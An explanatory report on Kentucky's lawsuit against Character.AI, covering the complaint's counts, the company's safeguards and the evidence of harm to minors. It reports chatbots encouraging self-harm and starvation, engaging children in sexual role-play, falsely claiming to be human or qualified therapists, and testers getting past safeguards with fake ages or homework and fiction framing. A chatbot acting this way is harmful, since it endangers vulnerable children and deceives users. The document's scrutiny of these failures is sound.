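# Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI over child safety

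## What is Character.AI, and what did Kentucky file against it?

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Inc., a California company, and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The company makes Character.AI, a website and mobile app where people, including children, talk with chatbots that play characters. Coleman alleges that these chatbots have encouraged self-harm and drawn minors into sexual conversations, while the company told the public that its product was safe. The suit was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

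The case is *Commonwealth ex rel. Coleman v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, No. 26-CI-00029. "Ex rel." means that the state is the plaintiff and Coleman brings the suit on its behalf. The case is before Judge Phillip J. Shepherd in Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court in Frankfort. Lawyers from Coleman's office and a private firm, Motley Rice, represent the state and have asked for a jury.

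The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the case, is 52 pages long and makes allegations that the state has still to prove. In January, the public could read only a redacted version. Before suing, Coleman's office had obtained documents from the company, some of them marked confidential, and a state statute and a signed agreement limited what it could publish from them. Its lawyers filed the redacted version and asked the judge to keep the full one under seal temporarily, taking no position on whether the redactions should last. The redactions removed important passages. One sentence is cut off after "Multiple Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to", and the example chats that should follow are missing.

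### The product

Unlike users of a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, Character.AI users pick a persona to talk to. Oberoi (2026) explained in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that they can choose fictional characters, romantic partners and imitations of celebrities, and that some users come for companionship. A chatbot that holds personal, ongoing conversations in such a role is commonly called a companion chatbot.

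The company made many of the characters itself, and users made others. To create one, a user gives it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. Every character runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence. When a user sends a message, the model uses the character's definition and the conversation so far to predict what the character would say next, so nobody writes the replies in advance. The Kentucky Attorney General describes the product as designed for interactive entertainment and "not optimized for factual accuracy". Users can type to characters or, since June 2024, talk to them in voice calls.

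According to the complaint, the company opened the website to the public on about 16 September 2022 and released the phone app on about 23 May 2023. The complaint also lists the app as free to download, with a paid tier called c.ai+ at $9.99 a month. Subscriber benefits include characters with better memory and no waiting room when the site is busy.

Coleman's lawyers say Character.AI has over 20 million monthly active users and that over 180 million people visit its website each month. Both numbers come from Demand Sage, a statistics website, not from the company's own records. They are hard to reconcile unless the larger one counts visits instead of people, so they are best treated as rough. The lawyers also cite an August 2025 press report that users chat for more than 2 billion minutes a month. That is about 100 minutes for each of 20 million users, but an average would not show how much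 any heavy users chat. Coleman says Kentucky has "tens of thousands" of active users, thousands of them under 18, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*.

Some of the characters come from programmes for small children, including *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Until late 2025, users under 18 could chat freely with a character on any subject. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end these open-ended chats for under-18s the following month. Kentucky sued about six weeks after the change was due to take effect, and alleges that a child can still get access by giving a false birth date.

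### The company

Shazeer and De Freitas worked on conversational AI as engineers at Google before founding Character Technologies in 2021. Shazeer became chief executive and De Freitas president. Both returned to Google in August 2024 under an unusual deal in which Google licensed the company's language model and hired the founders but did not buy the company. *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau) puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

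The remaining company was small and had lost the people who designed its technology. Its employees took over ownership, and by the summer of 2025 they numbered roughly 70, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company's top lawyer served as interim chief executive, according to Law360's *Character.AI General Counsel Will Become Interim CEO*. In June 2025 the company hired Karandeep Anand, a former executive at Meta and at the financial technology firm Brex. The founders had been trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. Anand told *Wired* that the company "gave up" on that goal, Futurism reported.

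Anand was in charge when Kentucky sued, and the two founders had been gone for more than a year. In September 2026 the company announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that he was leaving to join Disney as chief technology officer. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters from the platform, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. By October the chief executive was Colin Adams, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed on 12 October for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. By early December it had a deal to sell, according to Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026).

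### What kind of lawsuit this is

Kentucky's case is a civil enforcement suit, which a state brings to stop a business from breaking state law and to make it pay for past violations. Coleman's authority comes mainly from the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA), which bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade. The act lets him sue when he has reason to believe that someone is using such a practice and that a suit would be in the public interest. He can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and for civil penalties, which go to the state, not to victims.

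Families had already sued the company. Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful death suit against it in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following long use of Character.AI. To win compensation, a parent in her position has to show that the product caused her child's death. Coleman can win penalties under the KCPA without tying any particular death to a chatbot, but he has to prove that the company wilfully acted deceptively or unfairly toward Kentucky consumers. That depends on what the company did and what it knew. Harm to children is still relevant to his case because it bears on whether the company's promises of safety were false.

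On the day Kentucky filed, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that there was an agreement in principle to settle several of the family cases. Kentucky had not agreed to settle, so its claims were unaffected.

The lawsuit is a civil case, so Coleman charges no crime and nobody faces prison. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

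Kentucky Attorney General Coleman is suing in two capacities. The first is the state's "sovereign" capacity to enforce its own laws. The second is *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", a doctrine that lets a state sue to protect the well-being of its residents in general, without any of them joining the case. The doctrine, which also covers adults, grew out of the English crown's guardianship of children and others who could not look after themselves. Coleman relies on it most visibly in his claim to the company's profits, for which he has no consumer statute to cite. His lawyers also invoke the state's sovereign immunity, which they argue bars the defendants from bringing counterclaims against Kentucky in this case.

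### The five counts

A count is one separate legal claim within a complaint. Kentucky makes five:

1. The defendants broke the KCPA by presenting Character.AI as safe, suitable for young users and responsibly moderated when they knew of widespread harmful chats with minors.
2. They broke the same act by collecting what children disclosed to chatbots and using it to train their language model and earn subscription revenue.
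3. They handle the data of children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, which the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (KCDPA), the state's new privacy law, requires.
4. They violated other privacy protections in Kentucky's statutes and constitution by gathering children's sensitive data without parental consent or adequate security.
5. They enriched themselves unjustly, through data and subscription fees that they obtained by deception, and should give up the proceeds.

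The complaint relies mainly on the first two. According to the law firm summary Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*, most of the complaint concerns the general consumer protection law. None of the laws behind the complaint was written specifically for AI. The newest, the KCDPA, had been in force for one week when Coleman filed this suit, his first under that law.

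All five counts rest on Kentucky law, and Coleman's lawyers expressly disclaim any federal claim to keep the case in state court in Frankfort. A defendant can often move a lawsuit to federal court if it turns on federal law, and the lawyers use several paragraphs of the complaint to argue in advance that this one does not. The family lawsuits cited in the complaint were all in federal courts.

### Who is being sued

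The three defendants are Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas. Some early coverage added the product as a fourth, though a product cannot be a party to a lawsuit. Howlett, for example, wrote in *KY sues company that created Character.AI, chatbot blamed on 2 teenage suicides* that Coleman had sued the company, "its owners and its product, Character.AI". The company and product are easy to confuse because the company trades under the product's name. Coleman's own lawyers define "Character.AI" as the product, then write that Character.AI "announced" changes to its policy. "Owners" is also imprecise, because the employees had taken over ownership after the founders left.

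Google is not a defendant either, although it was one in Garcia's case. Kentucky's complaint often mentions it as the founders' former employer and the holder of the 2024 licence.

### What the two sides said in January 2026

Coleman presented the suit as a matter of protecting children. In a statement that WKMS carried, he said the United States must lead in developing AI, but "it can't come at the expense of our kids' lives". He promised to hold AI companies to account before another family lost someone.

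His office's announcement was less precise than the complaint on two points. It cited the deaths of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, and dated the girl's to 2025. The complaint dates her death to November 2023. Her parents sued in 2025. The announcement, as apparently reproduced in Queen (2026), *Kentucky Attorney General Sues Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Maker*, also accused the platform of a "total lack of age verification". The complaint acknowledges that the company said in late 2025 that it had begun rolling out age assurance, meaning checks that go beyond asking for a birth date, but alleges that these checks do not work.

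In the company's first response, a spokesperson said that it was reviewing the allegations and that the safety of its users, "including younger audiences", was its highest priority. The spokesperson added that the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for under-18s in the United States. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* carried much the same statement. The company's response did not address any specific allegation, which is normal on the day of a filing. Its main point was the removal of open-ended chat, which began in November 2025, while much of Kentucky's case is about the three years before that.

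The spokesperson also expressed disappointment, saying the company had been "in regular communication for months" with Coleman's office and would have preferred to keep talking. The state's request to seal the full complaint supports at least part of this, since it describes documents the company had produced and a confidentiality agreement between the two sides.

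## What does Kentucky say is wrong with the product's design?

Most of the facts alleged in Kentucky's complaint concern how the company built Character.AI. Attorney General Coleman calls the chatbots "Defective by Design" and attributes the harm to a series of features. According to the complaint, a child can get in by typing any birth date and then meets characters that behave like people. The child comes to trust them, and some of their replies are harmful. The complaint says the filters miss those replies and parents never see them. The company has changed several of these features since October 2024, so the strength of each allegation depends partly on which version of the product it describes.

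### Signing up

The complaint says that until late 2025, the app asked new users for a birth date and accepted whatever they entered. The company's other protections for minors depended on that date. A 12-year-old could open an account by claiming to be 13. Once the app had separate versions for teenagers and adults, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult version.

The company has largely conceded this point. In December 2024 a spokesperson told CBS News that users reported their own ages and that the site had tools to stop anyone who failed the age check from trying again. Those tools can only stop a child who gives a true age the first time. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later required the company to answer questions about its practices from July to September 2025. eSafety concluded in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that Character.AI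 and three rival services lacked robust age assurance in that period, so children could still reach adult features.

### Characters that seem human

Coleman alleges that the company deliberately made its chatbots lifelike, which misleads users into thinking they are talking to a person. A child who thinks of a character as a friend may tell it private things, take its advice seriously and come to prefer it to other people. He cites a June 2025 advisory in which the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent. The advisory is about AI in general, so it makes this harm plausible but doesn't show that it happened on Character.AI. As evidence that it did, his lawyers cite App Store reviews from August 2024, which they took from Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

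The company displays a notice in each chat that the character is not a real person. Coleman objects that a character's replies may contradict the notice. This can happen because the notice is fixed text, while the model writes each reply in character, and a human character would say that he is human. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted that the state alleges the company failed to tell families about this, among other omissions.

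Coleman's lawyers present the website's statement that characters are "good at pretending to be real" as marketing, but the quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a help page for users who suspected they were talking to a human, and it reads as reassurance that they were not. The company can cite the page as an honest disclosure, though Coleman can reply that the company would hardly have needed it if nobody had been confused.

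Realism is also much of the product's appeal. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that role-playing and writing stories with the characters could "ignite imagination". It still recommended that no one under 18 use the app, reasoning that adolescence is a time of experimentation and emotional upheaval.

### Filters that miss harmful replies

The text used to train a language model can include sex, violence and self-harm, and the model can produce similar content. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company knew this and released the model without rigorous moderation. He calls its filters "reactive rather than preventive". He cites a reporter's test in November 2024, in which a chatbot encouraged a user registered as a 16-year-old to eat dangerously little. The platform's warning appeared only after the harmful exchange, and the conversation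 continued.

The company described a more thorough system to eSafety. It said it used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to screen both users' messages and the characters' replies. It said it also blocked certain keywords on the adult version and set the classifiers to remove more on the under-18 version. It said it had screened the training data for its under-18 model too, which seems to conflict with Coleman's description of models trained on "vast, uncurated" data. The two accounts may be about different years, since his complaint goes back to the launch in 2022. eSafety did no technical tests and published no figures on how often the filters failed.

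Outside testers have found many failures. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a family advocacy group, used accounts registered to children and logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. In one, a character told a child account to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from parents. The group published its findings in September 2025, well after the company had introduced a separate model for teenagers. The count shows that filters let such replies through, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would see one.

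Filtering single messages also allows the rest of the conversation to continue. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa described an undated test, quoted in a filing in the company's bankruptcy, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and the exchange turned sexual. The filter removed one message, and the character then proposed moving to a private chat.

The company had 37 people working on trust and safety in September 2025, a large share of its small staff. Sixteen were moderators, and 11 of those were contractors. Over three months, the company confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography and 642 about self-harm. Those counts would leave out anything users never reported, and a child who likes a character has little reason to report it.

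### Characters presented as therapists and doctors

Coleman alleges that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors give minors mental health advice without any qualifications. Part of the danger, he says, is that a sympathetic reply can feel like help and delay a teenager in crisis from seeking real help. He cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

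He also relies on Common Sense Media's November 2025 assessment, which found that chatbots miss warning signs. The group argued that teenagers trust chatbots on mental health because the same chatbots are good at homework. That reasoning applies better to ChatGPT than to an app for talking to fictional characters.

More direct evidence comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom. According to its newsletter, The Spark, the reporter Effie Webb tested characters on the platform in 2025. Several, including a "doctor" and a "therapist", implied they were real humans, and some claimed medical qualifications. In December 2024, the company had already chosen to keep such characters and strengthen the notice telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. Coleman objects to that choice because the company could have banned the characters.

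### Parents and warnings

The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the design shuts parents out. Chats are private, so a parent cannot notice when a conversation has turned to sex or self-harm. His lawyers write in one paragraph that Character.AI "lacks parental controls", but later, more accurately, they describe a parental tool that the company released in March 2025 and call it ineffective.

The complaint also accuses the company of giving no clear warning that its chatbots could produce sexual, violent or psychologically harmful material. Parents who see characters from children's television on the app may let their child use it, when a warning would have made them refuse. The company's notices that characters were not real people were useful, but they did not warn parents about what those characters might say to a child.

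### What the company changed, and how Kentucky answers

The company announced its first main set of safeguards on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. Its post, *Community Safety Updates*, described a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, keywords about suicide or self-harm trigger the pop-up. The company also listed changes to its models for minors, better detection of rule-breaking, a revised disclaimer and a notice after an hour of use. Futurism covered a later update in which the company was still promising the disclaimer, the hourly notice and a separate model for under-18s.

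Coleman replies that these measures were neither standard in the industry nor sufficient, though he does not say which standard he means. The company's own answers to eSafety support a better argument. In mid-2025, the pop-up for adult accounts still depended on a list of terms in the user's message, while on the under-18 version a classifier also checked the character's replies. A child who had signed up as an adult therefore had the weaker protection, and only after using one of the listed terms.

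The restricted teen experience followed on 12 December 2024, three days after two more families sued in Texas. In its post, quoted by RetailWire, the company said it now had "two distinct models and user experiences", one for teenagers and one for adults. It hoped to make the teen model less likely to produce "sensitive or suggestive content", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Teenagers would see only characters that the company's safety staff had reviewed, and could no longer create public ones.

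Coleman counters with complaints that users sent the company in 2025, arguing that the exchanges they describe should not have happened if the teen restrictions worked. One is the March email about a hostile chatbot that Oberoi described after the state released the unredacted lawsuit. The argument holds only for users on the teen version, because a child on an adult account would instead show that the age check failed. Oberoi noted that the lawsuit does not give the ages of those involved, though it does say that some were children.

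On 25 March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, a weekly email showing parents how long their teenager spent on the platform and with which characters, but not what anyone wrote. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported that the company called it "an initial step". THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) quoted the company's post, which described the company as "a small team" that included many parents.

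Coleman points out that a teenager could stop the emails by changing the address on the account, or open a new account with a false birth date. The teenager also has to choose to switch the tool on, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI gives parents insight into their teens' chatbot use*. The tool may help in families where the teenager is happy to share, but it does little for a parent whose child is hiding something. A parent who gets the email can see that a child spent two hours with a character, but has to ask the child what they talked about.

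Character.AI announced its largest change, the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, on 29 October 2025. It set a deadline of 25 November, with an initial limit of two hours a day, and said it would introduce age assurance (MLex, *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat*, 2025). Child safety advocates praised the move, but the planned age checks drew questions (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). One critic told Fortune (2025) that the company had left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent.

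Coleman says that children can still reach the chats by giving a false birth date, and that the replacement feature, Stories, shows minors explicit romantic relationships and violence. Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users* explained that Stories users pick characters, a genre and a premise, then choose from a set of options instead of typing messages. This removes most of the back-and-forth behind the state's worry about attachment, so its remaining complaint about Stories is about content.

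His last objection is that the company acted voluntarily and can reverse the change "at any time", which is his main reason for wanting an injunction even if the restriction works. This concern is more practical now that the company is selling itself, because a new owner may want the younger users back.

eSafety reported that in early 2026 Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed chat from the under-18 version there, some months after the deadline the company had announced. The company also told eSafety that it was developing a way to detect distress from a conversation's emotional tone, which might identify a distressed child who never uses a listed term.

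### Does the under-18 restriction work?

Company staff have said the new age check goes beyond the birth date and works in stages, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Software first estimates a user's age from login information, activity on the platform and data from other companies. If that is not enough, the user may have to supply a selfie and then an identity document. Persona, an outside firm, handles the documents and keeps them for a week. A child may still be able to open an account with a false birth date, but the software should later identify some of those who do. The company has not published how many it misses.

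Coleman alleges "upon information and belief" that the checks fail, which means that he believes this but does not know it first-hand. His best evidence is a *60 Minutes* report from 7 December 2025, in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message. His lawyers say the investigation took place after the company announced its changes, but they do not say whether it took place after 25 November, when the restriction was due to be complete. The researchers may therefore have tested the old system or a partial version of the new one.

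There is little evidence from 2026. Internet Matters, a British child-safety charity, says Character.AI rejects anyone who enters an age under 13 but lets users register as 13 to 17 with no check. To chat, users have to take a selfie and may have to show identification. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says Character.AI has no age verification and that users can easily enter a fake age. Hwb's guide is undated, but it describes the company as still "working to ban" under-18 chat, so it probably predates the new checks.

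In March 2026, Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reported that youth accounts could still open disturbing scene descriptions and generate images from them. This failure of content control outside the chats supports Coleman's point that removing open-ended chat did not make the rest of the app suitable for children. In October 2026, Oberoi tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour described in the unredacted complaint, but he was testing what the chatbots said, not whether a child could gain access.

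Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the restriction in 2026, such as one measuring how many of a large group of teenagers can pass as adults. Without one, Coleman's claim that the restriction is ineffective and the company's claim that it has closed open-ended chat to minors are both unproven.

### "Defective", but not a product liability case

Coleman calls Character.AI "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product". Those are the terms of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries their products cause, but none of the five counts is a product liability claim. Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety (US)* said the state was suing partly under product liability law, an understandable mistake given Coleman's wording.

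Kentucky therefore has to use its design allegations mainly to support its claims under the KCPA. They can help prove deception, because a company that knew its filters were failing would have misled parents by calling the product safe. They can also help prove unfairness. Coleman argues that offering children this design was itself unconscionable and caused harm that families could not reasonably avoid.

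By this route, the state does not have to tie a defect to a particular child's injury. But the company's lawyers can argue that a filter that misses things is a product flaw, and that selling a flawed product is not in itself deceptive or unconscionable. Civil penalties also require wilful violations, so a merely careless design would not justify them.

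## What evidence of harm does the complaint present?

Attorney General Coleman draws his evidence from the company's records, earlier lawsuits by families, and tests and surveys by outside groups. Most of it concerns what the chatbots wrote to users. It is fairly strong on that point but much weaker on whether those messages injured anyone, which is harder to prove.

### Why Kentucky blacked out the company's records

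The KCPA lets the attorney general demand documents from a business he is investigating. One section of the act, KRS 367.250, bars him from publishing them "beyond the extent necessary for law enforcement purposes in the public interest". Under the state's agreement with Character Technologies, the company could mark documents as confidential, and Coleman's office had to black out the marked parts in anything it filed in court.

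The Kentucky Attorney General's lawyers needed Judge Shepherd's permission to keep the full version of the complaint sealed. Kentucky courts presume that the public may read court records, and a judge can seal one only if the reasons for secrecy outweigh that presumption. The Attorney General argued that witnesses and companies would be reluctant to hand over documents in future investigations if the state published what it received. His lawyers did not argue that the contents of this company's documents deserved secrecy. They reserved the right to challenge the redactions, planned to ask the company to accept a less redacted version, and drafted an order that allowed later review of the company's confidentiality markings.

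The redactions made the January complaint appear to rely more on second-hand evidence than it did. The state left in whatever was already public, so readers could see press reports, surveys and allegations from other people's lawsuits, but not the company's user figures or the chats that the state had apparently taken from the company's documents.

Coleman filed the unredacted version on 7 October 2026, five days before the company filed for bankruptcy, and his office shared it with Reuters. The next day, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) described several chats and a user complaint that were redacted in the January version.

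### How many minors had accounts

Some of the redacted passages gave user numbers. A coalition of states made the main ones public on 14 October, when it cited Kentucky's complaint in a notice to the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states reported that company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of them, almost 10%, had a declared age under 18. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) gives much the same totals for the accounts whose data the company planned to sell.

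These figures are better evidence than the Demand Sage estimates in the January text because they come from the company, but they count accounts rather than people. Some users will have opened several accounts, and others will have tried the app once and left. Users also reported their own ages. The states told the bankruptcy court that the company had probably classed a significant amount of children's data as adult data, so minors probably held more than 2.1 million accounts.

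Neither number is specific to Kentucky. The state has about 1.35% of the US population, so if Kentuckians signed up at the national rate, they opened roughly 290,000 accounts and gave an age under 18 on about 28,000 of them. This estimate makes Coleman's claim of thousands of active under-18 users in Kentucky plausible but does not confirm it.

Coleman's lawyers also allege that the company tracked its US users by age group, including children under 13. If they are right, the company could see how many declared minors it had throughout the period when it let them chat freely.

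### The chats and user complaints from 2025

The state says the chats that Horwitz described all date from 2025, which matters because the company had already introduced its separate model for teenagers by then. In one chat, a user felt bad about their appearance, and a chatbot insulted them and recommended starvation to lose weight. In another, a user was considering self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged it. If the transcripts are accurate, they are direct evidence of what the chatbots wrote.

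But Horwitz noted that the circumstances behind the chats were unclear. The filing leaves out some users' ages, so some may have been adults. Users can write their own characters, and subscribers can steer the tone of a reply, so someone may have made a character cruel on purpose, such as an adult writing dark fiction. Coleman could answer that the company's filters should stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm no matter who designed the character. That answer is convincing if the user was a child, but less so if an adult had asked for a villain.

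It is also unclear how common such chats were. One paragraph of the January complaint gave a count of chat threads of a certain kind, but the state redacted both the count and the kind, and Horwitz did not report either. People use the platform so heavily that even a very good filter would let some harmful replies through, so a handful of examples cannot show whether the company's filters failed rarely or often.

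Users' complaints to the company also help Coleman because they bear on what the company knew. On 14 March 2025 a user told its help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive. The chatbot had mocked the user as a child with a mental illness and urged suicide, according to the messages that Horwitz quoted. The help centre sent an automated reply saying that it would look into the report.

Coleman's lawyers write that "another minor" submitted a complaint on 8 June, and they blacked out its subject in January. The word "another" implies that the March user was also a minor. The lawyers also cite a 20 January email from a reporter about marketing the company had sent her, but the redactions hide what she objected to.

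The March email gave the company notice of a serious failure, and its date is known. The automated reply does not prove that any employee read the email, and a few complaints would not show a pattern. But the company's answers to eSafety included hundreds of user reports about self-harm, which suggests that it received many more than a few.

Other states have also investigated Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) described the result of the investigation as "potential" consumer protection and privacy violations, which stops short of saying that the company broke the law. Bot Mutiny listed minors' exposure to sexual content, violence and self-harm among the subjects of the investigation.

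### The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta

Coleman's most serious evidence concerns two children outside Kentucky who died by suicide. He takes nearly all of it from their parents' lawsuits against the company.

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, began using Character.AI when he was 14. His parents had limited his internet access until they thought he was old enough, and had warned him about predators and bullying, but they had never heard of large language models. According to the lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia, they saw a sharp decline in his mental health within a month or two. He withdrew from people, spent more time alone in his bedroom and began having problems at school. He was also diagnosed with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder.

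Sewell had sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and he became attached to one called "Dany". He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about her or go a day without her, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. Coleman's complaint reproduces screenshots of the chats, which he says show a chatbot encouraging Sewell to be involved only with it and, later, echoing his suicidal thoughts. In the last exchange, Sewell told Dany that he was coming home. According to the lawsuit, he died seconds after the chatbot replied.

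Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, was 13 when she died on 8 November 2023. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued in September 2025. She was closest to a chatbot called "Hero", based on a character from the video game *Omori*. Her parents allege that Hero told her how much it loved her, that other chatbots had sexual conversations with her, and that one of them described violent and abusive acts. She grew distant from her friends and family. Around October 2023, she told Hero she was planning to write a suicide letter. When the police opened her phone after her death, they found the app open on a "romantic" conversation.

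According to the December 2025 *60 Minutes* report, which Coleman also cites, Juliana said on the app 55 times that she intended to end her life. Despite this, the company did not alert her parents or try to get her help.

The screenshots are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote to these two children, and the company can check them against its own records. But the families' lawyers chose the excerpts, and the rest of the conversations might give a different impression. Garcia's case settled, so no jury heard the evidence. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app maker's website, reported that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

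Both deaths also came before the company announced its first main safeguards in October 2024, so they are evidence about the early product and cannot show whether later versions were safe. They may be most useful to Kentucky for showing what the company knew and when. Once Garcia sued, its executives had a detailed account of one child's conversations and death, which makes it harder for them to say they were unaware of the risk when they later promised safety.

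Coleman mentions three other lawsuits by families in one sentence. In a Texas suit filed in December 2024, parents reported that minors had harmed themselves after using the app. In September 2025, parents in Colorado and New York alleged that the app had exposed their children to highly sexual conversations.

### Tests by outside groups

Testers who pose as children control the age on the account and what the user types, and they know which character replied. The transcripts from 2025 leave these details unclear. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman relies on several such tests, including a *Futurism* reporter's conversation in 2024 with a character that promoted anorexia. He says it was one of many pro-anorexia characters with tens of thousands of user interactions. Those figures suggest that ordinary users were also talking to these characters, which a test alone could not show, but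 they don't give the users' ages.

Common Sense Media rated Character.AI's risk to teenagers "unacceptable" in an April 2025 assessment. It concluded that the company designed its chatbots to form emotional bonds with users but gave them poor guardrails. It found a particular problem with voice calls, where teenagers could easily get sexual role-play and dangerous advice. The assessment is the reviewers' judgement of the product as a whole, and Coleman quotes no failure rate from it.

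The researchers in the *60 Minutes* report found chatbots impersonating famous people. One posed as the American football player Travis Kelce and talked with a teenage participant about using cocaine together. Coleman does not say how many characters the researchers tried before finding this one, so the test shows that a teenager could have such a conversation but not how likely it was.

A more systematic test in October 2026 involved a different product, ChatGPT. According to Brinsa, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds. From each account, its researchers asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then pressed for up to 20 minutes on each of the 71 safe answers, sometimes saying the question was for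 homework or fiction. This raised the number of tests with a harmful answer to 98 (82%). OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the method was not applied consistently across AI products.

ChatGPT is a general assistant, so these percentages don't directly measure Character.AI's safety. The jump from 41% to 82% is still relevant because it suggests that safeguards that hold at the start of a conversation can fail later. Character.AI's users have long conversations, often in the form of fiction. A test of a few direct questions could therefore miss much of the risk on a companion app. This is also a reason to give less weight to Oberoi's failure to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026.

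The same researchers linked each ChatGPT account to a parent's account to see whether OpenAI would warn the parent. Two of the four parent accounts received an alert, both about suicide and self-harm. So by 2026 a large AI company could alert parents to such conversations at least some of the time. Character.AI might have tried something similar after Juliana's repeated statements, but the test does not show whether a small company could reasonably have built such a system by 2023.

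### Surveys of teenagers

Coleman uses surveys to argue that the danger reaches many children. The main one is Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of just over 1,000 American teenagers, in which 72% said they had used an AI companion and 52% were regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month. The 52% is a share of all the teenagers surveyed, though Coleman's lawyers write "of those teens", which could suggest a share of the 72%. The lawyers also report that more than a third of teenagers choose AI companions over people for serious conversations.

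The survey covered AI companions in general, and most of the teenagers in it probably used other products. The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so the survey's 72% would be about 15 million. Character.AI had 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18. Even if several times that many teenagers had claimed to be adults when they signed up, the total would still be less than 15 million.

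A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, is further from the subject. Laird and colleagues published it in October 2025 in a report on AI in schools. Most students said that they "or a friend" had had a back-and-forth conversation with AI, for academic or other purposes. The number is larger because it includes friends, and it is less relevant to the complaint because it also covers schoolwork. The more useful result for Coleman is that 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents, which supports his argument that parents may not learn about a problem in time.

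Neither survey measured injury, and both count people as users whether they practise a job interview with a chatbot or confide suicidal thoughts to it. The surveys are evidence that a design flaw in a companion chatbot could affect many children, but Coleman must rely on his other evidence to show that Character.AI had such flaws.

### Did the chatbots cause harm, and does Kentucky have to prove it?

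It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. Sewell's decline began after he started using the app, which fits his mother's account. But anxiety and depression often first appear in adolescence, and they may lead a teenager to spend more time with a chatbot. The illness and the chatbot use could also make each other worse. To distinguish these possibilities, a court would want the complete chats, medical and school records, and expert evidence about what else was happening in the child's life. Coleman's complaint contains little of this, presumably because he is not seeking compensation for either death.

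Juliana's 55 statements are evidence that she was suicidal and that the company missed repeated chances to get her help, but they do not show why she became suicidal. Her parents' allegations about the chatbots' declarations of love and sexual messages are more relevant to the cause. Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina suggested a possible mechanism on *60 Minutes*, saying that chatbots designed to please their users exploit children's vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable explanation of how a chatbot might deepen a child's attachment, but it is not evidence about what happened to Juliana.

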